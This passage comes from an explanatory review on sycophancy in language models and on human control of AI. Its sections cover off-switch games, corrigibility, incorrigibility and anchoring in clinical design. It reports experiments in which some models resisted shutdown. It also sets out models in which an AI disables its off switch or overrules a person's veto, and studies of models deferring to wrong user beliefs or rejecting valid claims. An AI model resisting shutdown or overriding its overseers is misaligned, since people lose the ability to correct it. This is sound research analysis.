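The trade-off wasn't universal. On PopQA, the same training improved Llama-3.1 in every respect. Training to keep right answers worked in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, and in 9 of those 12 the model became worse at using at least one form of evidence. This count includes any decline, however small. Llama-3.1's 3-point decline on TruthfulQA, for example, amounts to about two questions, because the test set has only 120. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3-8B, which was already hard to sway but became easier to sway after the training.

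Training Llama-3.1 on both lessons together prevented most of the damage. On EX-FEVER, the model kept most of its new resistance to pressure and lost none of its ability to use evidence. This suggests that much of the harm came from training only on examples where changing the answer was wrong, which don't teach a model when it should change its answer.

Joint training wasn't reliable, though. In 7 of the 16 combinations it improved one behaviour but worsened another, and on AQuA it made Llama-3.1 give in more often. The evidence in these tests always supported the right answer, so a model could score well by accepting every note, even if it couldn't tell sound evidence from unsound.

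### Does the model want to please the user?

Ma's results come only from small models, but Shapira and colleagues found a similar connection in four frontier models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They argue that following a user's mistaken belief is one case of *in-context updating*, a model's broader tendency to revise its answers in response to whatever the prompt contains. Sometimes the model gives the user's word too much weight.

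The first experiments varied who made a claim. Each prompt contained a question that the model could answer correctly, plus a sentence supporting a wrong option. The sentence gave the user's belief, a friend's guess, a professor's or textbook's answer, or an answer that several independent sources agreed on. Models followed the user more often than the friend, but they followed the credible sources much more often than the user. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%.

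Answers from a lookup tool were particularly persuasive, and most of the models were nearly as likely to follow a user who merely said that the tool had given an answer. They were responding to how good the evidence sounded, even though they couldn't check that the user had run the tool.

When the user and another source backed different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer usually sided with the more credible source. If these changes came mainly from a tendency to agree with the user, the models should have sided with the user instead.

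The researchers also varied the audience. In some prompts they told the model that the user would see its answer and could respond, and in others that only a private grader would see it. In both versions they said that only factual correctness would affect the score. The user's wrong belief had about the same influence either way.

A model that hadn't understood who would see its answer would produce the same result, so the researchers asked the models who would receive the reply and gave them a small game. Choosing RELAY earned points only if the user received the reply, while SAFE earned a fixed number regardless, so in some versions the better choice depended on who would receive the reply. The models understood the instructions and used them when they mattered.

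This is good evidence against the idea that a model privately sticks to the right answer but tells the user something else to please them. It doesn't rule out the wish for approval as a contributing cause. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so training could produce a habit of agreeing that persists when no user is watching. The statement that only correctness counted may also have reduced any attempt to please in both conditions.

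### Opus and Sonnet

If deferring to users is part of a broader tendency, models that defer less should also learn less from other sources. To test this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had got wrong and suggested the *right* answer to each. These made up half the questions.

Claude Opus 5 followed the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 followed it 78% of the time. Opus would score much better on an ordinary sycophancy test. But when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus followed it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Since half the suggestions were right, Opus must have rejected at least 46% of the right ones. The medical models that rarely abandoned an answer, right or wrong, behaved similarly.

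Opus also distinguished less sharply than Sonnet between users and trustworthy sources, though Sonnet was too easily swayed by users. Opus's odds of following a suggestion were about 1.4 times as high for a trustworthy source as for the user, while Sonnet's were more than ten times as high.

The researchers point out that Opus may have been surer of its answers, and a very sure model should change its answers less for any source. So they also compared each model with itself, before and after simple treatments for sycophancy. Most of these were instructions that warned the model about deferring to the user and mentioned no other source. The instructions also made models less likely to follow the trustworthy sources. Larger drops in following users went with larger drops in following other sources, with a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models.

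When users stated an opinion without giving a reason, such an instruction cut the share of answers that one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, changed under their influence from 57.4% to 21.8%. It also cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 57.0% to 35.9%. The instruction had much less effect when the user gave a reason, even an empty one such as saying that the wording ruled out the other options. The model then still changed 79.2% of its answers, down from 89.7% without the instruction.

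### Removing a thousand weights

These experiments show that the two behaviours increase and decrease together, but not that they share an internal mechanism. Shapira and colleagues investigated whether they do by removing weights from two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. This method requires access to a model's weights, so they couldn't use it on Opus or Sonnet.

For each model, they collected 512 conversations in which it had given in to a user. They then estimated how much each weight contributed to giving in. If w is the weight and ℓ measures how improbable the model finds the sycophantic reply, then

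effect of removing w ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

A large positive score means the model would be less likely to give in without that weight. The researchers made a similar estimate for neutral questions and ordinary instructions, and protected the weights that mattered most for those. They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, which is about one weight in every ten million.

The share of answers that Llama changed under the user's influence fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's fell from 51.3% to 29.4%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location made almost no difference. Most other abilities survived. The models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so they had not lost the general ability to learn from context.

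The models did become worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources. None of the conversations used to choose the weights had mentioned such a source. The table shows how far a claim moved each model's log-odds towards the answer it named:

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User names a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| User names the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
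| Reliable source names a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source names the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

Suppose Llama gives the right answer a probability of 5%, and a reliable source then names that answer. A shift of 6.14 would raise the probability to 96%, but a shift of 2.86 would raise it only to 48%.

By this measure, removing the weights did more harm than good in Llama. It reduced the influence of users' wrong answers by 35%, but it also reduced the influence of reliable sources' right answers by 53%. In Qwen, the benefit outweighed the harm, with reductions of 42% and 25%.

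The researchers then chose weights again, this time using only conversations in which a model had followed a reliable source. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before, far more than chance would produce among billions. When they repeated the original selection with different examples, 70% to 85% of the weights matched. So the two behaviours share many weights, but less than half as many as they would if they were a single behaviour. Because the overlap is only partial, it might be possible to change one without the other.

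Removing the weights had no consistent effect on flattery, such as excessive praise for a user's poem. If flattery depends on different parts of the model, developers may be able to train models not to flatter without making them worse at learning from their users.

Ma and colleagues also found that, on TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in giving in were among the 50 most involved in using evidence. This is weaker support than the results from removing weights, because the measurements of both behaviors compare a conversation that has a second message with one that doesn't, and any second message might affect many of the same neurons.

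They also found that the two behaviours shift a model's internal activity in similar directions, with a similarity between 0.40 and 0.84, where 1 means identical. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a reason for caution about such figures. Lee got a similarity of 0.785 from a related measurement, but withdrew the result because shuffling the labels, which made the comparison meaningless, still gave 0.6 to 0.9.

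### Steering one behaviour without the other

If the two behaviours overlap only partly, it may be possible to isolate the harmful part. Ma and colleagues tried this with *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it answers. They found one pattern for giving in and another for using evidence, then subtracted from each the part that it shared with the other:

new pattern for giving in = old pattern − its projection onto the pattern for using evidence

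They did the same the other way round. Each new pattern is at right angles to the other behaviour's original pattern, so the method is called orthogonalised steering.

Ma and colleagues tried 36 settings on TruthfulQA and counted those in which the model gave in no more than before and made better use of evidence, both in a note and in the user's claim. Orthogonalising raised the number from 5 to 10, so 26 settings still failed, and the gains in the successful ones were tiny. In the best result for Llama-3.1, the model gave up five fewer right answers and corrected three more errors after a note and one more after the user's claim. They present this only as a preliminary exploration.

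Ordinary steering worked less well for Lee. With strong enough steering, Qwen3-4B gave up none of its right answers, compared with 6.1% before. But the share of errors it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, so its accuracy didn't change.

### Rewarding sincere answers

Mytsyk and colleagues tried to reward models for saying what they believe. Their method uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec designed for surveys where nobody can check the answers. The model answers the same question 64 times, and each time it also predicts how many people would say "true". An answer earns

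log(share of the 64 replies that gave it ÷ share that the replies predicted)

plus a second term that rewards accurate predictions. If 60% of replies say "true" and the typical prediction was 50%, then "true" earns log(0.6 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.18, and "false" earns log(0.4 ÷ 0.5), or about −0.22. The reward therefore favours answers that are more common than expected. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough replies, a reply that reports the model's own belief earns more on average than one that repeats the user's.

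Training reduced the share of answers that SmolLM3-3B changed because of the user's opinion from 23% to 4%, and raised its accuracy with the opinion present from 80% to 93%. The training needed no answer key, but it used roughly eighty times as much computing as Wei's method. With the ordinary prompt, three of the other four small models became more sycophantic by up to 3 points, though none of those changes was statistically significant. The theory behind the training may not explain its success, since rewarding only accurate predictions worked nearly as well.

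For the emergency doctor, the method has a deeper problem. It rewards the model for keeping its existing belief and treats following the user as dishonest, but a model that sincerely reports its belief can still need information from the user, such as the swollen calf. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that if a model's belief were wrong, the reward would preserve the error. They didn't test whether the trained models still respond to good evidence.

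### Checking the reasoning

Another approach leaves the model's training unchanged and checks the reasoning behind each answer. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, uses a second model as a judge. The judge isn't given the right answer. It checks that the reply has all the required parts, that the reasoning is consistent and that the conclusion follows from it. When the user has applied pressure, the judge also rejects any answer that rests only on the user's stated belief. After a rejection, the first model tries again using the judge's criticism, up to a set limit.

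Having a judge check whether a model's conclusion follows from its reasoning is a better test than checking whether its answer changed. If a user gives a sound reason, the model can use it in its reasoning and pass. If the model argues against the user's claim but then accepts it, the judge rejects the answer, even a correct one.

But the rule excludes testimony. Suppose the doctor has seen something that isn't in the chart and types only "I think this is a pulmonary embolism." The model's only reason to consider the diagnosis more likely is that doctors who say this are often right, and a judge following the rule could reject that reason as relying on the user. On the second attempt, the instructions also tell the model to ignore every hint from the user, so it would discard good hints along with bad ones.

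Chang's results show the risk of too much scepticism. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, accepted only 40% of valid claims about cause and effect. It rejected the claim that striking a match caused it to light, on the grounds that oxygen was also necessary. Chang reports that the checking process made models more likely to accept valid claims and reject invalid ones, but didn't test which part was responsible. The process also takes extra time, with the leading models tested averaging 1.8 retries per question.

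### Room to think again

The easiest remedy may be to let the model write more before it settles on an answer. Lee gave four small models multiple-choice questions, then objected to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could then write a reply before choosing again, up to a set number of tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Model and questions | Limit | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
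|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |

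With more room, the models corrected far more of their errors and gave up only slightly more right answers, if any. Lee also derives a simple rule for when an objection helps. If a model corrects a share c of its wrong answers and gives up a share k of its right ones, the objection raises its accuracy only if

accuracy before the objection < c ÷ (c + k)

A model that is usually right has more right answers to lose, so it needs to be better at keeping them. The rule also fits a test in Chang's paper, in which users told models that their answers might be wrong. GPT-5.2 corrected 64.9% of its wrong answers and gave up 12.7% of its right ones, so objections should improve its accuracy only if it starts below about 84%. Its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 84.5%.

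However, Lee's gains may have little to do with the objection. The models had to give their first answer as a single letter, with no reasoning, but could reason after the objection. That might have helped just as much without the objection. The objection also contained no information about the question, so these results don't show that longer replies help a model use what a person knows. In the medical tests, where the clinician did offer arguments, more reasoning made GPT-5 keep more of its right answers but correct fewer of its wrong ones.

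Longer replies may still weaken the link between giving in and correcting errors. Lee trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to predict which *wrong* answers the model would correct, then used it to predict which *right* answers the model would give up. In all three models tested, the classifier improved on predictions based on the model's own confidence when replies were short, but it added nothing when they were long. It seems that a model with no room to reason has little more than a general readiness to change its answer, while one with more room can treat correcting an error differently from giving in.

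If that holds for larger models, the trade-off Shapira and colleagues found may be smaller in ordinary use. Their prompts told the models to return only the letter of the chosen option.

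## Why does it matter for human control that an AI treats human judgement as evidence?

When a chatbot gives an emergency doctor a bad answer, the doctor can ignore it. That safeguard weakens when an AI system acts by itself, for instance by spending money or running code. People then need a way to stop the system, and a capable one might be able to prevent them from doing so.

An objection such as "don't do that" also differs from a diagnosis such as "I think this is a pulmonary embolism", because people usually know more than an AI about what they want, while a doctor may know no more than the AI about the embolism. Some researchers have tried to base human control on this private information. If an AI aims to give people what they want but is unsure what that is, a person's objection is evidence that its plan is a mistake, so the AI has a reason to let people object.

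### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this argument as a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

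Suppose the human knows U and allows the action only if U is positive. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the best it could do without the human, is then

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over everything the robot considers possible. The first term is the value of waiting, because the human lets good actions through and turns bad ones into 0. The second is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better.

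For example, an AI assistant could book Alice an expensive hotel. It estimates that the booking is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Booking without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice accepts a good booking and refuses a bad one, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. Her judgement is therefore worth the difference, 6 − 2 = 4.

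If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, the gain falls to 4 − 10e, and it disappears when she is wrong 40% of the time. The gain also shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If it thinks the chance that she wants the room is p, and p is at least a half, the gain is 10 × (1 − p − e):

| Assistant's confidence that Alice wants the room | Alice never errs | She errs 5% of the time | She errs 20% of the time | She errs 40% of the time |
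|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −3 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | −4 |

With these stakes, the assistant gains by asking only if Alice is wrong less often than the assistant would be. An assistant that is certain gains nothing by asking, and loses if she ever makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human isn't fully rational, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

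Sometimes an AI shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also warn against making an AI more uncertain than the evidence justifies. In their simulations, exaggerated doubt made the robot more willing to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

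The argument works only if the AI thinks the human's choice depends on U. If it thinks the off switch is pressed at random, it has no reason to wait. In the example, asking an Alice who answers by tossing a coin is worth 1, while booking at once is worth 2. This is another reason to worry about training models to ignore what users believe. The studies of that training didn't test whether it makes a model harder to stop, but an AI that gave human judgement no weight would lose this reason to accept a veto.

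### Obeying orders or learning from them

An AI that obeyed every order would also be under human control, but it would repeat every human mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a robot a series of orders and usually but not always picks the best action. A robot that always obeys does exactly as well as its orders. A robot can instead treat the orders as evidence of what the person wants and choose the action that best fits what they want.

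The researchers prove that a robot that learns from orders, if it has a correct model of the person, does at least as well on average in every round as a robot that always obeys. The best such learning robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. Over time it follows only the orders that are right, so its advantage over the obedient robot comes entirely from disobeying.

Suppose Alice has chosen quiet hotels for nine trips and then asks for a room above a nightclub. An obedient assistant books it, while one that has learned from her earlier choices may suspect that she misread the listing. But she might want to go dancing. If the assistant's model of her covers only price, noise and distance from the station, it can't represent that reason, and a request based on something only she knows will look like an error.

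Milli and colleagues simulated this problem by leaving out some of the features the person cared about. The robot then disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still outperformed the blindly obedient one, so it is safer to give a robot too many features than too few.

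"Should Robots Be Obedient?" also tests a way for a robot to detect that its model of a person is missing something. The robot obeys the first ten orders while checking whether, under its model, it would have followed each one had it been the first order it received. A robot that knows almost nothing about a person should find nearly any first order reasonable. If it would have rejected many of them, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. In the simulations, this check helped robots whose models were missing features and didn't hurt the others.

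### Actions as signals

A robot may also fail to accept correction because it reads too little into what people do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives the example of a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from blocks, when only the person knows which shape they want. At one point, shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B allows it at the side or on top.

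Suppose the robot assumes that the person is simply doing the task. It expects a person who wants A to put a block at the side every time, and a person who wants B to do so half the time, so a side block doubles the odds of A. If the robot starts with a 25% chance of A, a side block raises that chance only to 40%, and the robot adds a block that completes B. It also completes B if the person puts the block on top, so a person who wants A has no way to get it. The same happens whenever the robot starts with less than a one-in-three chance of A.

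The robot does better if it assumes the person is also trying to tell it something. Someone who wanted B could have made that obvious by putting the block on top, so a block at the side is strong evidence for A. Sher and McKenzie's listeners made a similar inference when someone said "half-empty" instead of "half-full". Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in a certain class of games, interpreting actions this way lets the person communicate any goal, whatever the robot believed at the start.

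The proof assumes that people choose their actions with the robot in mind, and earlier researchers warned that such a robot could misread people who don't. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it would still respond more to what people do, which gives them more control over the result.

### When the AI has private information too

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In one of their examples, an AI has some code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

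| Computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best by saying yes only on version 2.0, and the average value is 1. If the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average is 1.75. So even when the person is perfectly rational, the AI that serves them best sometimes acts without permission.

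Garber and colleagues also prove that the AI never needs to ask if the human's information adds nothing to its own, and that it can always ask if its own information adds nothing to the human's. On this argument, people keep a say only as long as they know something relevant that the AI doesn't. That is worrying if AI systems come to know nearly everything that people know about a case, though they may take longer to learn what people want. Giving the human more information can also backfire, since in some games it makes the AI ask less often.

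An AI's question can also be evidence for the human. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf is about to give way. Fetching an item from it would be worth −840, compared with +430 if the shelf were sound. The human operator can't see the sensor readings and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. For her, fetching the item is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she would let the robot continue even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty, so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses. If she knew that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it when it asked.

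### When the AI starts with the wrong beliefs

All these results depend on what the AI believes about people. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when a programmer gets those beliefs wrong. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the broader theory behind the off-switch game, an AI learns what a person wants from what they do.

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half, while a safe one is worth 1 to everyone. One AI in ten has a sign error in its program and believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. A person's orders can change which value it thinks is more likely, but both are higher than 1, so it takes the risky action regardless. In 5% of all cases, the AI is faulty and the action harms the person. Averaged over all cases, this is a loss of 2.5, which is more than the maximum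 gain of 2. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty AI sees no reason to obey it.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that an AI could refuse to defer even without a programming error. Suppose the hotel could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking it without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answers are always right. But the assistant might mishear her, or she might not be honest about what she wants. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, booking without asking is worth more on average.

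If 2% of her answers were misleading, the assistant would book the room even after hearing her say no. Her refusal would lower the chance that she wants the room from 90% to about 16%. But the room is worth an average of 45 to her if she wants it and −5 if she doesn't, so booking still looks worthwhile. An AI can therefore treat a veto as strong evidence and still overrule it.

Neth assumes that misleading answers are equally common whatever is at stake. If Alice made mistakes mainly when she hardly cared, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of human error, the assistant would have more reason to ask. The broader problem remains, though. Designers make an AI uncertain because they can't write down exactly what people want. If the AI's willingness to defer depends on its starting beliefs, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which Neth thinks is probably just as hard.

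### An AI that has finished learning

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, describes an objection to this whole approach. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, and is aimed at the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch game. In the post's illustration, people have built an AI that tries to satisfy their preferences, and it announces that it will fill the universe with paperclips in their favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is but has no doubt that people want the paperclips, which is the belief they most need to correct.

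The counterargument is that uncertainty gives an AI a reason to defer only while it has something left to learn from people. As it observes them, it learns less from each new objection. Once it has taken account of all the evidence it can get, including people's objections, it does whatever looks best on average given any doubt that remains. An AI that foresees this may also resist being switched off before then, so that it can finish learning and then act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their game, in which the off switch is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

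An AI that treats human judgement as evidence could stop deferring to people once it was confident that it knew what they wanted. If it had learned correctly, this would do no harm, because it would be doing what people want. But if its starting beliefs ruled out the truth, more evidence could make it more confident in a wrong answer, and people would lose control when they needed it to correct the mistake.

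One reply is that learning may never finish, because people's wishes change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a person's preference to change in every round, so what they do now can always reveal something new. This helps only if the AI's model accounts for such changes. Even then, the AI could listen to an objection and overrule it, as in Neth's example.

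Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that a request to shut down is strong evidence that continuing could be catastrophic. An AI that would rather keep running may prefer to stop once asked, much as Thorstad's dog wants to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. On this view, those who expect AIs to resist shutdown in a catastrophe have to explain why the AIs would be so confused about human wishes or care so little about them.

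Thorstad cites experiments in which models solved maths problems after learning that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. Three of the 13 models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2%, 0% and 72% respectively. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models never resisted once they learned the reason for the shutdown. That fits Thorstad's argument, but the models may just have been following a clearer instruction, and continuing would have done no harm in these tests. Neither the experiments nor the argument shows what a model would do if it were confident that the people asking it to shut down were wrong.

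### Oversight that doesn't rely on the AI's judgement

Carey concludes instead that a shutdown mechanism should work even if the AI is wrong about what people want and how reliable they are. The mechanism would be a small, separate module that detects shutdown commands and overrides everything else. Engineers could check its code thoroughly, which they can't do for all of an AI's beliefs.

A human override can work alongside an AI that learns from people. Suppose an assistant is about to book a hotel and Alice says no. If her refusal only stops the booking, the assistant may suggest a similar hotel tomorrow. If the assistant also treats her refusal as evidence of what she wants, it can look for a cheaper one. The override matters when the assistant wrongly concludes that she doesn't know what she wants, because her refusal still stops the booking.

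In Carey's example, a built-in shutdown command makes the average result positive. The person orders the safe action and then a shutdown. A working AI completes the safe action, worth 1, before shutting down, while a faulty one shuts down before it does any damage, so the average is 0.9. But this fails if the faulty AI can find a way to act so that the command never applies. A large reward for shutting down would make even a working AI shut down when it should be helping. Compensating the AI for exactly what it loses by shutting down isn't reliable either, because even a tiny benefit from avoiding shutdown would lead the AI to avoid it.

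More recent work tries to remove the AI's reason to avoid being switched off. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to alter any goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts changes to that goal. Unlike the off-switch game, it doesn't require the AI to already be trying to satisfy human preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes staying open to correction a goal in its own right, so that developers don't have to specify everything people value. They would still need to train accurate measures of the safety goals, and those measures could be wrong in situations the training data don't cover.

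Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference about how long they keep running. They tested this in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to get more time. The trained agents came close to choosing short and long runs equally often, and collected nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. Thorstad objects that this can make an AI much less useful, because more time often lets it do more good. A perfectly neutral agent still chooses the shorter run half the time, however many extra coins the longer one offers.

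## Which designs keep the information and limit the anchoring?

A hospital can limit how much a doctor's opinion influences an AI without retraining the model, for example by controlling when the AI sees the opinion or by asking the doctor for something other than a diagnosis. These choices also affect how much the AI's answer influences the doctor, which matters because a doctor's opinion adds little once it just repeats the AI's.

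### Committing first

One design has the doctor and the AI answer separately and then compare their answers, so that neither can anchor on the other's first answer. The software has to withhold the doctor's view until the AI has answered, because telling a model to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's isn't enough. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model was given that instruction and still copied doctors' diagnoses.

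*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the human side of this design with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. An AI gave a confidence rating for each finding and flagged those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's ratings from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the ratings and could change their answers. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 expert radiologists had reported it.

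| | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings reported, if not critical | 76% | 65% |
| Flagged findings reported, if critical | 67% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

The two accuracy rows cover only findings on which the researchers expected experts to agree. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong, but the difference was very small for findings that were critical for the animal.

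The best evidence of anchoring comes from the AI's flags. A finding that the AI rates at 61% is barely more likely than one it rates at 59%, but only the first is flagged with a red triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it. The other group, which made nearly all of its diagnoses before seeing any flags, reported 25% and 40%, so much of its jump must come from differences between the findings themselves. The larger jump in the first group suggests that the triangle also influenced the radiologists.

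Committing first protected the radiologists from the AI's mistakes, but it also kept them from learning much from the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and about 5% of the ones that differed from the AI's. Their final accuracy was 90%, compared with 94% for the AI alone. Even so, the group that saw the AI's output from the start did little better, at 91%.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people rarely revised because reopening a finished case takes effort, like returning to an interrupted task. They also cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse their own decisions. The radiologists who committed first felt the AI slowed them down, although both groups took about the same time per image. That group had only eight people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but 70 changes in more than 10,000 diagnoses is very few.

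### When the AI shows its sources

People don't always stick to their first answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 exam-style questions. After each answer, they saw the answer of CORA, an AI system that looks up and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and they corrected 110 of their 215 initially wrong answers.

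These doctors had to read and assess sources, whereas the veterinary radiologists got only a percentage and a flag for each of 33 findings. That may be why the doctors revised so much more, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

The sources also made wrong answers more persuasive. The table covers the 219 decisions in which either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

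| Doctor's view of the sources | Switched to CORA's right answer | Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The researchers didn't vary the sources at random, so the table doesn't prove that the sources caused the switches. A doctor who was already starting to agree with CORA's answer may have judged its sources more generously.

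Trusting the sources was usually reasonable. On questions where most of the doctors who rated them saw support for CORA's answer, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% on the other questions. If anything, the doctors trusted CORA too little. They ended up right in 141 of the 219 decisions, but would have been right in 171 if they had followed CORA every time.

That doesn't mean doctors should always follow such a system, because the written question contained everything relevant and the doctors had no private information. With a real patient, a guideline can support the AI's answer for most people with the same chart, while the doctor has seen something that makes this patient an exception. Chanda and colleagues show that good citations can lead people to abandon a right answer, so a design that shows sources should also include a question about whether anything about the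 patient makes them inapplicable.

### Releasing context in stages

Forensic scientists have a similar problem with anchoring. A fingerprint examiner who sees the suspect's print first may then find matching features in a smudge from the crime scene. Dror (2025) reports in *Biased and Biasing* that examiners also learn about the suspect's criminal history more than 40% of the time, although it has no bearing on whether two prints match. Dror argues that willpower doesn't remove such biases and that trying to suppress them can make them worse.

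*Sequential unmasking* controls the order in which the examiner receives information. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene and records what it shows before seeing the suspect's print. In the original version, examiners could change their first analysis without limit as long as they documented the changes. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) points out that documenting a biased change doesn't make it less biased. It suggests that a laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete any.

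Their most interesting proposal is that examiners record their confidence before they see the suspect's print. They could then revise a tentative judgement fairly freely, but changing a confident one would require a blind review by a second examiner, or the laboratory might forbid it. A hospital could apply the same rule to an AI. If the AI confidently rules out an embolism from a patient's chart, then reverses that judgement after reading seven words from a doctor, someone should check why.

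Dror and colleagues argue for this procedure but do not report a trial of it. The procedure also works best when the information held back is irrelevant or can safely wait. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a later version, in which experts start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. These criteria can conflict, because the most relevant information may also be the most biasing.

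The pathologist who performed the autopsy on George Floyd, whom a police officer had pinned by the neck for nine minutes, declined to watch the widely seen video beforehand to avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer argue in *Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka* (2021) that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are a pivotal starting point and should not be hidden from the investigation. The autopsy found fentanyl and heart disease but no obvious injury to the airway, so a pathologist who ignored the video could have been badly misled.

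They suggest deciding what to withhold by swapping the identities of the people involved, keeping the other facts the same, and asking whether the conclusion should change. Race should not affect the conclusion, so an investigator can do without it, but the restraint is relevant. A developer could run the same check on an AI by changing the user's name or tone and leaving the medical observations as they are.

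### Does it help to read a test without the history?

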